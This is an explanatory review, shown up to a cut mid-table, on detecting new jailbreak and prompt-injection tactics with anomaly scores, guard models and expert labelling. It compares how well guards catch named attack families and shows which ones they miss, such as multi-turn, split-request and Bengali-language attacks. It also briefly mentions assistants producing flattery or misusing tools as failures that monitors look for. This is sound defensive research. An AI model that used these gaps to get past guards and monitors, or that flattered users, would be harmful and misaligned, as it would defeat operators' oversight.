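# Detecting new attack tactics against deployed AI systems with anomaly detection and expert feedback

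## What makes an attack new, and how a detector can notice it

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give the public access to a language model, a program that writes text in reply to what a user types. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or phishing emails, but some users look for inputs that get around the refusal. The companies respond by training classifiers on the attacks they have collected. These classifiers work well on inputs that resemble those attacks, but attackers keep producing different ones. With anomaly detection, the operator instead builds a statistical picture of ordinary use, scores each conversation by its distance from that picture, and has specialists read the most distant ones. The operator then uses their verdicts to update the detector.

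### What the operator can observe

A deployed system is an AI model in use by real users, together with its filters, logs and accounts. The logs contain prompts and responses, as well as tool calls and their results if the model can search the web, run code or operate other software. Every request has an account and a time stamp, so an operator can notice, for example, forty new accounts sending near-identical prompts within an hour, even when each prompt looks unremarkable by itself. An operator with direct access to the model can also record its hidden representations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing a prompt.

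*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts filters into those that check the prompt before it reaches the model, those that monitor the model's computation as it runs, and those that check the response before the user gets it. Some filters work on individual word fragments, some on a whole prompt or response, and some on the full conversation. A guard model is a classifier trained on labelled examples to mark conversations as safe or unsafe, and it usually runs just before or just after the main model.

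A separate guard is easier to keep up to date than the model itself. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that a frontier model's safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining is slow and expensive, while the operator can replace a small classifier much more often. A guard that is never updated also misses more attacks as time passes. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) observes that guards typically judge each prompt separately, so they do not detect when attacks as a whole have moved away from the known methods.

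### The tactic and the request it carries

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. Wang and colleagues describe an attack using a prompt P, a response R and a judge that decides whether R meets a harmful objective G. With a guardrail in place, the attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and R meets G.

Prompt injection is a wider and less settled term. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software security risks, distinguishes direct injection, where the user's own prompt changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, from indirect injection, where the text comes from an external source such as a web page. OWASP counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* instead treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal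 or others, such as leaking confidential data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) maintains an official taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which, according to an OECD summary, lists direct and indirect prompt injection alongside "misuse violations" and the security of AI agents. The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters more for detection than the naming dispute. In an indirect injection, the hostile text is in a tool result, so a filter that reads only what the user typed will miss it, and the account holder may be the victim.

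Most jailbreaks can be separated into an exploit *e* and a payload *p*, and Piet and colleagues write the malicious prompt as *e* | *p*. The payload is the harmful question, and the exploit is the wrapping that gets the model to answer it. People share general-purpose exploits because they work with many payloads. A tactic is the reusable method behind such exploits, rather than any one message that uses it.

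*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gives a rough count of the tactics in circulation. GPT-4 extracted the plain request from each of about 16,850 harmful prompts, taken from two public collections of real chats, and listed the tactics used around it. This produced 105,438 instances, more than six per prompt. Tactics with different names were often the same, so the team compared their definitions and grouped them into 5,688 distinct clusters. The count depends on GPT-4's reading and on the similarity cut-off the team chose. The study also used only conversations in which a moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the response, so it misses any tactic that kept both unflagged, the kind a defender would most like to see.

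With tactic and request apart, "new" can mean different things:

- **New wording of a known tactic.** Someone paraphrases a familiar role-play prompt. A guard with enough variants in its training data has a fair chance of catching it.
- **A new tactic.** The wrapping works in a way that no training example shows. The request inside may be years old.
- **A new harmful aim.** Someone asks, perhaps quite plainly, for help with a harm that the guard's categories do not cover. Here experts may need a policy decision before they can label the case at all.

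Qian and colleagues turn the middle case into a statistical test. Each known attack source (one attack method applied to one victim model) has its own distribution of hidden representations, P₁ to P_K. If Q_t is the distribution behind the prompt at time t, the null hypothesis is that Q_t is one of P₁, …, P_K, and the alternative is that it is none of them. An attacker who switches from one known method to another changes the stream, but the prompts still come from a known source, so the test should not raise an alarm. New wording is ideally another draw from a known P_k. The test is less able to distinguish a new tactic from a new aim, because a known method used for unfamiliar requests could also shift the representations.

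That confusion can affect evaluations. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that the prompts for one attack family in a public test set all shared the same underlying request. A detector could score well by detecting the request instead of the tactic. They rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and ran those requests with the attack text removed. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control, 100 harmful goals without any jailbreak technique, to check whether an anomaly detector responds to the adversarial framing or to the harmful content.

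### The precedent in network security

Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, trace what was probably the first definition of an outlier to Grubbs in 1969. They note that people first detected outliers in order to remove them, because outliers disrupted other algorithms. Around 2000, researchers became interested in the outliers themselves. The best-known application became network intrusion detection, where systems typically use pattern matching to catch known threats quickly and reliably, and an anomaly module to look for suspicious activity that nobody has catalogued. An AI system can divide the work the same way, with a guard model for known attacks and an anomaly detector for new ones.

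The most influential criticism of the idea also comes from network security. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argued that anomaly detection was popular in intrusion research but rare in working networks because machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A spam filter has examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an intrusion detector that has learned only from benign traffic must treat everything else as suspect. This is safe only if its examples cover all benign behaviour, which is the "closed world" assumption of the title, and real traffic is too varied for that. They added that an alarm shows only that something is unusual, while the person on duty needs to know whether it is an attack.

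Language models supply much richer descriptions of text than anyone had of network packets in 2010, which should soften the complaint about variety for conversations but has not removed it. Tehabsim and colleagues set the alarm threshold of MTK, a recent jailbreak detector, to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. The same threshold flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The second complaint applies however good the description is, because measuring how far a conversation is from normal use doesn't show whether the operator's policy forbids it.

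### Unusual is not the same as harmful

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines anomalies as all x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal data and τ is a threshold. The definition does not depend on whether x is harmful. In the paper's example, cats are normal. A dog comes from a different process, a LaPerm is a rare breed of cat, and a newly bred variety means that "normal" itself has changed. All three have low density, and essentially the same methods detect them. In a chat log, the dog might be a jailbreak, the LaPerm a question about medieval Icelandic tax law, and the new breed a wave of customers trying a feature launched that morning.

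"Rare", "harmful" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD, meaning unlike the data on which a detector was trained) therefore come apart in practice:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare but harmless | The question about Icelandic tax law |
| Rare but not OOD | An uncommon hobby that appears a few times in the reference set, the conversations that define normal |
| OOD but neither rare nor harmful | Everyday prompts from real users, scored against a curated collection |
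| Harmful but not rare | One jailbreak template that a botnet repeats a hundred thousand times |
| Harmful but not OOD | A jailbreak in fluent, ordinary prose |

Goldstein and Uchida note that in intrusion detection, as with the botnet, suspicious accesses can outnumber normal ones. An unsupervised method applied directly to the raw data then fails. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured the perplexity of jailbreaks, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. Fluent attacks assembled from human tactics scored about 8 or 9, while attacks from an optimisation method that often yields gibberish scored between about 2,300 and 4,300. A perplexity filter can therefore detect the gibberish but has little basis for detecting the fluent attacks. The same team's training set also includes the reverse case, prompts that have the form of a jailbreak but no harmful intent.

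### How much the detector learns from labels

Distance cannot settle what is harmful, so a person has to label examples, and detection methods differ in how much they use those labels. Unsupervised detection learns from unlabelled data alone. It assumes that most of the data is normal, so when the reference set is a chat log, it has to tolerate some undetected attacks there. Ruff and colleagues call this contamination and warn that more of it distorts the boundary further. Supervised detection, which includes guard models, has a label for every training example. Its weakness is that anything not normal counts as an anomaly, so the labelled anomalies rarely represent all future ones.

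Semi-supervised detection combines many unlabelled examples with a few labelled ones. Goldstein and Uchida instead use the term for training on normal data alone. Ruff and colleagues call that usage "confusing terminology" and reserve the term for methods that use both unlabelled and labelled data. Their definition fits an operator with millions of unread conversations and a few hundred expert labels.

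*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a comparison by Han and colleagues in which methods with labels for just 1% of the anomalies beat unsupervised ones. When attacks are new, how a method uses the labels also matters. In a small artificial example in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014), the training data held two clusters of normal points and one small cluster of anomalies, and two more anomaly clusters appeared only at test time. The method that performed best described normality, as unsupervised methods do, and used labels to adjust the description. The paper itself proposed this method, and the data were made to illustrate the point, but the underlying problem is general. A boundary drawn between normal points and *known* anomalies may leave new anomalies on the normal side.

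### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector scores 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real attacks (80 of 278, or about 29%). Precision affects experts most directly because they read the flagged conversations. It falls as attacks get rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

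In a live system, nobody knows all the numbers in the table. Experts read the 278 flagged cases and learn which are false alarms, but no one reads the other 9,722 conversations, which include the 20 missed attacks. To estimate recall on its own traffic, an operator has to send some unflagged conversations for review as well.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a new tactic starts to spread. The detector scores each conversation against the reference set and gives high scores to a few dozen that use the tactic, along with several hundred that are unusual but harmless. Applications commonly rank the scores and report only the top cases, according to Goldstein and Uchida. Here, the top cases make up most of the review queue, the list of flagged or sampled conversations that go to experts.

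An expert reads the exchange in each case and decides whether it is an attack, and this decision is the expert label. A useful record also names the tactic and the aim separately, so that the team can find the same tactic used with other requests. As the expert labels more cases, the few dozen cases begin to share a pattern, and the oddities turn out to be, for example, users pasting in an unfamiliar file format.

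The operator then updates the detector. They can add harmless oddities to the reference set, so that similar files score lower in future. They can also use confirmed attacks as labelled examples for the anomaly detector and as training data for the guard model. Ruff and colleagues note that some unsupervised methods can incorporate such labels gradually, as people investigate the alarms. Qian and colleagues' scheme can optionally add a detected source to the known ones, after which the test no longer treats it as new.

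The updated detector needs a fresh test on both the old attacks and the new one before it is deployed. Tehabsim and colleagues swapped some of the reference examples in existing detectors and recalibrated the threshold each time. Changing the examples to improve coverage of one attack family could reduce coverage of others. An average over all attacks can hide such a loss, so they recommend reporting recall for each family, along with the false positive rate on traffic like the deployed system's.

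## How guard models age, and what retraining without experts achieves

Expert time is the expensive part of that loop, so an operator will want to know how quickly a guard model goes out of date and how much of the updating can run without people. Piet and colleagues published the most direct test of both. They needed dated attacks and harmless prompts, but no existing collection had both reliable dates and reliable labels, so they built one. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

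### Ten months of dated attacks

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The team recovered 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 templates that worked in a single message and had a slot for any request. The archive records only votes, so the team simulated how people used the templates. In the simulation, a novice picks template *i* with probability proportional to *v*ᵢ, its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). An experienced user picks it with probability proportional to d*v*ᵢ/d*t*, the rate at which its net votes are rising. The team drew ten jailbreaks for each day, and each draw was equally likely to follow either rule. A template entered the pool on the day its net votes peaked, which the team treated as the day it went viral.

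The other 900 come from JailbreakHub, a collection from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites, and have real dates. Its labels were less dependable, and the team removed most of the 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks because they were role-play stories, single-purpose attacks or harmless text. Nearly all the remaining templates lacked a request, so the team added a different harmful request to each to prevent a detector from succeeding by memorising requests. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a public chatbot, in which the team found 54 more jailbreaks.

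The timing of most attacks therefore comes from a model of how users behave. The stream of attacks is also repetitive, with each JailbreakChat template drawn about forty times on average.

### How fast a fixed guard declines

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on the first month of data with human labels and did not retrain it. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months and averaged 4.2% over the whole period.

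The decline is credible, but its exact size is less certain. A false positive rate of 0.1% on 19,650 harmless prompts is about twenty prompts, so a few unusual ones can move the threshold. The team repeated the main experiment ten times and found a margin of two percentage points either way on the 95.8%, but they measured the last month only once.

An operator would not notice such a decline from the guard's own output. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, and a periodic check may find the problem only after days or weeks. Leong's partial remedy is to watch the guard's scores. Let F_ref be the cumulative distribution of scores during a calibration period and F_w that of the latest *w* scores. The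 monitor computes

D_w = sup_x |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|,

the largest gap between the two curves, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. With *w* = 100, it detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after about 40 prompts on average. Those shifts mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is a much cruder change than a new tactic appearing in a few conversations per thousand. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms also rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the threshold. And if the guard gives a new attack the same low scores as ordinary prompts, the curves hardly move at all.

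### Retraining on the guard's own labels

Self-training means retraining a classifier on labels it produced. Each week, Piet and colleagues use their current classifier to label all of that week's prompts. They add the prompts to the training set as though the labels were correct, train a new classifier on everything collected so far, and use it the following week. Humans label prompts only in the first month.

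At a 0.1% false positive rate, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of attacks, while the fixed one caught 95.8%. If there were about 3,500 attacks in the nine later months, the self-trained detector missed roughly ten and the fixed one roughly 150. Retraining with a human label on every prompt also gave 99.7%, but the team considers this prohibitively expensive in practice.

The method works when attacks change gradually. A variant of a familiar template is similar enough to earlier versions for the old classifier to label it correctly. The next classifier learns from that variant and can recognise attacks that differ slightly more from the original. Repetition in the data probably helps too, since it gives the classifier dozens of chances to learn a typical template.

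The team then looked for when self-training stops working. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate. Unless noted otherwise, the detector starts with one month of human labels and retrains weekly.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
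| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Frozen model with a trainable final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| Only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| Only the most uncertain tenth | 98.0% | 96.8% | not tested |

A week of labels seems to be too little for the classifier to learn to separate attacks from harmless prompts. It mislabels some prompts at the start and then trains on its mistakes. With only that week of initial labels, the self-trained detector could not reach a 0.1% false positive rate, and longer gaps between updates made it worse. Infrequent retraining did no visible harm by itself, since a detector that started with a full month of labels and retrained monthly still caught 99.7% of attacks in the last month of the data.

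The team chose the uncertain cases to save computing, reasoning that prompts near the decision boundary are the most likely to show drift. The classifier is also most likely to mislabel these prompts. An expert who labelled them would add information that the classifier lacks, while self-training only reuses the classifier's own guesses.

Several figures in the "own labels" column are lower than for a detector that never retrained. The team ran each variant only once, so differences of a point or less could be noise, and it is safer to conclude only that self-training lost most or all of its benefit. The "human labels" column barely changes, even for the small models and the long gaps, which suggests that bad labels caused the failures.

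A sudden change in tactics is even harder to handle. If the classifier scores a new kind of attack as harmless, self-training adds it to the training set as a harmless example, and the next classifier learns to let it through.

### Testing what a suspected tactic can do

For that case, Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which they call active monitoring. It needs no training and no human labels. It relies on the fact that a reusable tactic should also unlock forbidden requests other than the one it arrived with. The procedure has three steps:

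1. The monitor considers only conversations in which a moderation filter marks the response as harmful. This cheaply removes most ordinary traffic.
2. A language model separates the exploit from the payload and leaves an empty slot where the payload was. It did so correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The monitor fills the slot with ten known forbidden requests, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to another small model. If the responses cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

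Counting categories helps exclude single-purpose attacks. A long prompt written for one request often makes the model ignore the substitute request and answer the original, which produces ten harmful responses of the same kind. If the model refuses the substitutes, the prompt is probably not a jailbreak.

On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response, and 81.5% of all attempts, at a 1% false positive rate. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the miss rate, 4.1%, as the true positive rate.) Some false alarms were harmful requests that the small model answered even without a jailbreak. Others occurred because the moderation filter was sensitive to words such as "abuse", as when a user asked for a summary of a text about parents' awareness of child abuse.

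The self-trained detector did better than active monitoring on familiar attacks but worse on unfamiliar ones. The team tested both on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods of searching for text that makes a model comply, neither of which was in the dataset. About three-quarters of the 2,800 test prompts drew a harmful response. Of these successful attacks, active monitoring caught 79% for GCG and 51% for AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. The prompts came from only 24 GCG texts and 32 AutoDAN texts, each combined with 50 requests, so the percentages are less precise than the totals suggest, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Most of active monitoring's misses arose in the second step, where the language model had trouble separating the parts of a partly nonsensical prompt.

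Active monitoring found some attacks that the self-trained detector had missed on the main dataset as well. Of the attacks the detector missed, 57% had drawn a harmful response, and the monitor caught three-quarters of these. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new threats for analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the classifier's training set. They advise against retraining automatically on the monitor's verdicts because it has a higher false positive rate.

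The monitor also has a gap at its first step. It does nothing further unless the moderation filter flags a response as harmful, so it would miss a tactic used for a harm outside the filter's categories.

The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. It covers reusable, human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message, and leaves out attacks spread over a conversation. All of its dated data are from 2023. Self-training worked because that year's public jailbreaks drifted slowly, and an operator would have to check whether attacks in current traffic do the same before relying on self-training.

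### Recall depends on the kind of attack

A guard can be excellent on one kind of attack and useless on another. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen guard set-ups on nine attack methods, with Llama-3-8B as the protected model. The table shows recall, calculated from the share of attacks they report each guard lets through, for three guards that read only the prompt: Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier; WildGuard, a larger language model trained for moderation; and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

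| Attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| AutoDAN (optimised readable text) | 58% | 98% | 99% |
| TAP (another model refines the prompt) | 6% | 94% | 93% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (mutated human templates) | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 6% | 50% | 64% |
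| MultiJail (requests in Bengali) | 0% | 20% | 65% |
| ActorAttack (several messages) | under 1% | 24% | 26% |
| X-Teaming (several messages, adapts) | 0% | 2% | 4% |

Prompt Guard scores almost perfectly on human-written templates and their mutations, but close to zero when another model rewrites the request. The larger guards do well on more kinds of attack, but their scores drop sharply when the request is broken into pieces, written in a less common language or spread over several messages. Six of the nine rows use 100 prompts each, which is enough to show differences this large.

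The guards also ran at different false positive rates, so their columns are not directly comparable. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look alarming. When Piet and colleagues held Prompt Guard to a 1% false positive rate, it caught 86.9% of their attacks, some of which came from JailbreakHub, the collection used for the first row.

A miss by the guard does not always lead to harm, because the model may still refuse. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, criticise earlier evaluations for testing only the model, without the filters that surround it in deployment. Wang and colleagues tested guards and the model together. Prompt Guard let every Bengali request through, but only 4.4% of them obtained a fully harmful answer. The model offered little protection against X-Teaming, which succeeded in 91% of attacks without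 a guard. When GuardReasoner checked both prompts and responses, 95% still succeeded.

Guard models also did much worse on unfamiliar prompts in other tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of ten guard models from seven organisations, reports a 57.2% fall in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. It suggests that the guards may have been trained on benchmark prompts. In a more extreme case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a test that overlapped with public data. Its F1 was zero on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JBB-Behaviors.

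*GuardNet* attributes the collapse to memorisation, but the two tests may also have measured different things. JBB-Behaviors contains plain requests with no jailbreak around them, and Wang and colleagues build their attacks from the harmful ones. A detector built to recognise prompt injection is unlikely to flag a plainly worded harmful question. If so, what was new was the aim of the requests, and the score is weak evidence of how the detector handles new tactics.

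### What makes a test of novelty fair

Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector caught 99.7% of attacks sent after the data it learned from, but 10% to 14% of successful attacks made by a method absent from that data. Both are legitimate tests of detecting new attacks, but they measure different abilities.

Splitting the data by date comes closest to an operator's experience. The detector trains on everything before a cut-off date and is tested on everything after it, including old attacks that people still use. Those repeats keep the average score high, so tactics that first appear after the cut-off need a separate figure. All the data the detector learned from should also predate the test, which is hard to guarantee with pretrained models. Meta released Llama-3.2 in 2024, so its pretraining text may include jailbreaks posted publicly in 2023. The "first month only" detector may therefore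 have started with some knowledge of attacks from the following nine months.

Holding out a whole attack family is a stricter way to test detection of new attacks. The tester removes one family, meaning every example of one attack method, from the training data and the data used to set thresholds, then tests on that family alone. This is repeated for each family. The results can still mislead if the held-out family comes from the same dataset as the training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, Fomin (2026) measured this effect by holding out entire datasets.

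Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden representations. The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. With ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test sets, AUC was 0.996. When the test dataset was left out of training, AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

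The explanation lies partly in how people assemble these collections. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so any trait that identifies the dataset, such as the layout of an email, also gives away the label. A separate classifier could name a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. To find which features acted as such shortcuts, Fomin retrained the detector with each dataset left out and computed

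r_j = min_i w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j,

where w_j is the weight of feature *j* in the full classifier and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset *i*. A value near 1 means that the feature matters whichever dataset is missing. A value near zero, or a negative one, means that its usefulness depended on a particular dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts in this sense. Single-label datasets are not the whole explanation, because a sizeable gap remained on datasets that mixed attacks and harmless prompts.

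JailbreaksOverTime has a similar structure. Its harmless prompts come from WildChat, and nearly all its attacks combine jailbreaks from two collections with requests that the team inserted. Some of the 99.7% could therefore reflect differences between the sources. The weak results on GCG and AutoDAN are at least consistent with that.

Testers need to hold out requests as well as tactics from the training data. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies attacks that extract confidential text from a model's context, uses separate test sets for unseen content with known attack templates, known content with unseen templates, and unseen content with unseen templates. A detector that does well on the first set and badly on the second has learned the templates, which a tester could not determine from a single mixed set.

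Finally, the tester has to check for leakage, meaning test prompts that also appear in training in some form. Removing exact duplicates is not enough. For each held-out source, *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) counts the prompts that share any run of 13 consecutive words with the training data and measures how close each prompt is in meaning to its nearest training example. The second check is necessary because two collections can contain paraphrases of the same template with almost no wording in common. JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts described in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), records each prompt's source, so a tester can hold out whole sources. Its "tactic" column doesn't let a tester hold out individual techniques, because it records only whether a prompt uses some evasion technique, not which one.

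Without such checks, a high score on a held-out family is hard to interpret. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn and reported 99.98% average recall with no false alarms. All four are attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so the held-out family may closely resemble the other three. Each test also had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that would be about 3,000 false alarms daily.

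## Scoring a single conversation against normal use

Piet and colleagues' self-trained guard caught few attacks that used methods absent from its training data. An anomaly score needs only examples of ordinary use. It assigns each conversation *x* a number S(*x*), and the operator flags *x* if S(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. The main scores measure how predictable the text is, how much its meaning differs from that of earlier conversations, or how unusual a model's internal state is after processing it.

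### Perplexity

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a conversation of T tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ).

The term −log p is the surprise of one token, so perplexity depends on the average surprise. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8.

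An ordinary language model measures how much a conversation differs from general text. To measure how much it differs from normal use, the operator can first fine-tune the model on harmless conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) did this with both the users' and the assistant's messages, and used the mean perplexity per token as the score.

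One weakness is fluent attacks, which had low perplexity in the WildTeaming measurements. Another comes from the averaging. Suppose an ordinary conversation has 500 tokens with a surprise of 2 each, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. Now change it in two ways:

| Change | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| 10 tokens rise from 2 to 8 | 2.12 | 8.3 |
| 200 tokens rise from 2 to 3 | 2.40 | 11.0 |

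The mildly odd conversation scores higher than the one with a short, very strange passage. In a conversation of 5,000 tokens, the same ten strange tokens would raise the average by only 0.012.

Feng and colleagues looked at individual tokens and found that many were surprising in a response full of extravagant flattery. Perplexity helped to detect such responses. When an assistant misused a software function, only a few tokens stood out, and the average surprise across the response barely moved. An operator could instead score short windows of tokens and keep the highest score. But a long harmless conversation contains many windows, any of which could be unusual, so the threshold would have to be higher.

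Averaging can also hide a strange response when the prompt is long and ordinary. The operator can avoid this by applying the formula to the response tokens alone, with the prompt as context. A score based only on the prompt cannot detect a strange response, because the score is the same whatever the model answers.

### Distance between text embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The reference set becomes a cloud of points, and the score is the distance of a new point from that cloud. A common version uses the *k*-th nearest neighbour:

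S(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖,

where z is the new conversation's vector and z_(k) is the *k*-th closest vector in the reference set. Using the tenth neighbour, say, instead of the first gives some protection against contamination. If three undetected attacks are in the reference set, a fourth attack of the same kind still has to be close to seven other conversations before it gets a low score.

A density method fits a probability distribution to the points that represent normal conversations and gives high anomaly scores to points where the density is low. A Gaussian mixture, for example, models normal use as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, which might correspond to coding questions, translations and homework.

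These scores detect unusual topics and styles more readily than harmful intent. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tested a nearest-neighbour score on twelve collections of harmful text. Its AUC was between 0.77 and 0.84 on the six collections of toxic or hateful text, but between 0.22 and 0.67 on the six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Four of those last six values were below 0.5, which means that the harmful requests tended to look more normal than the harmless ones. This is probably because many harmful requests are short, plain instructions, like most of the prompts in the reference set.

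### Mahalanobis distance on internal activations

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, but normal conversations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If the reference vectors have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, the distance of a vector z is

D_M(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

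If two features have a mean of zero, variances of 4 and 1, and no correlation, the distance is √(16/4) = 2 for the point (4, 0) and √(9/1) = 3 for (0, 3). The point (0, 3) is nearer the centre in straight-line distance but gets the higher score, because normal data rarely lie that far out in its direction.

The covariance also makes it possible to detect unusual combinations. Suppose that both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then scores about 1.0 and (1, −1) about 4.5, though neither value is unusual by itself. Similarly, a conversation that combines an ordinary customer-service style with an ordinary chemistry question might score high.

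An operator can apply the formula to text embeddings or to a model's hidden representations (activations). Feng and colleagues ran harmless conversations through a guard model, recorded the activations of its final hidden layer at the last token, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to them. The last token is useful because it is the only position with access to the whole conversation, since each position in this kind of network takes in only the text up to that point.

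Their comparison supports that choice. They added Mahalanobis scores to a guard that on its own caught 38.8% of harmful conversations on average. Scores computed from last-token activations raised this to 44.8%, while scores from activations averaged over all tokens raised it only to 39.3%. Averaging may dilute a short anomaly here, as it does with perplexity. Last-token activations from a model without the guard's training gave 39.4%, so the source of the activations mattered too.

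The best layer is less certain. Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, compared layers using pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmless and one harmful. The two kinds were easiest to separate in the middle layers. They suggest that early layers capture surface features, while the last layers are specialised for the model's original training task. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' use of a guard's final layer, because that guard's task was to separate safe from unsafe.

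Estimating Σ is a practical difficulty. With 4,096 activations per token, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if the reference set has fewer conversations than activations, Σ has no inverse. Hua and colleagues first compressed the activations to 256 numbers and then used a standard correction known as shrinkage:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ (tr(Σ)/d) I.

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(Σ)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ is between 0 and 1. The correction moves the estimate towards equal variance in every direction, which prevents directions with almost no recorded variation from dominating the score.

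Activation scores take little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Hua and colleagues found that scoring added 4% to 5.5% to the time the model takes to read a prompt, and their score is ready before the model writes its first word. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an online interface usually doesn't have. Such a company would have to run a separate model to get activations, or use text embeddings instead.

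### Trust The Typical and its evidence

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues argue for training detectors on safe prompts alone, because lists of known attacks always lag behind attackers, while legitimate use is concentrated enough to model directly. They trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and chats.

T3 starts with the vectors from three embedding models. In each model's space, it draws a ball around every reference prompt that reaches to that prompt's *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It draws a similar ball around each new prompt, but this one reaches to the *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. Four features describe how the new prompt and the reference set overlap:

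| Name in the paper | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies inside any reference ball |
| Density | How many reference balls contain it |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball |
| Coverage | Whether that ball contains any reference prompt |

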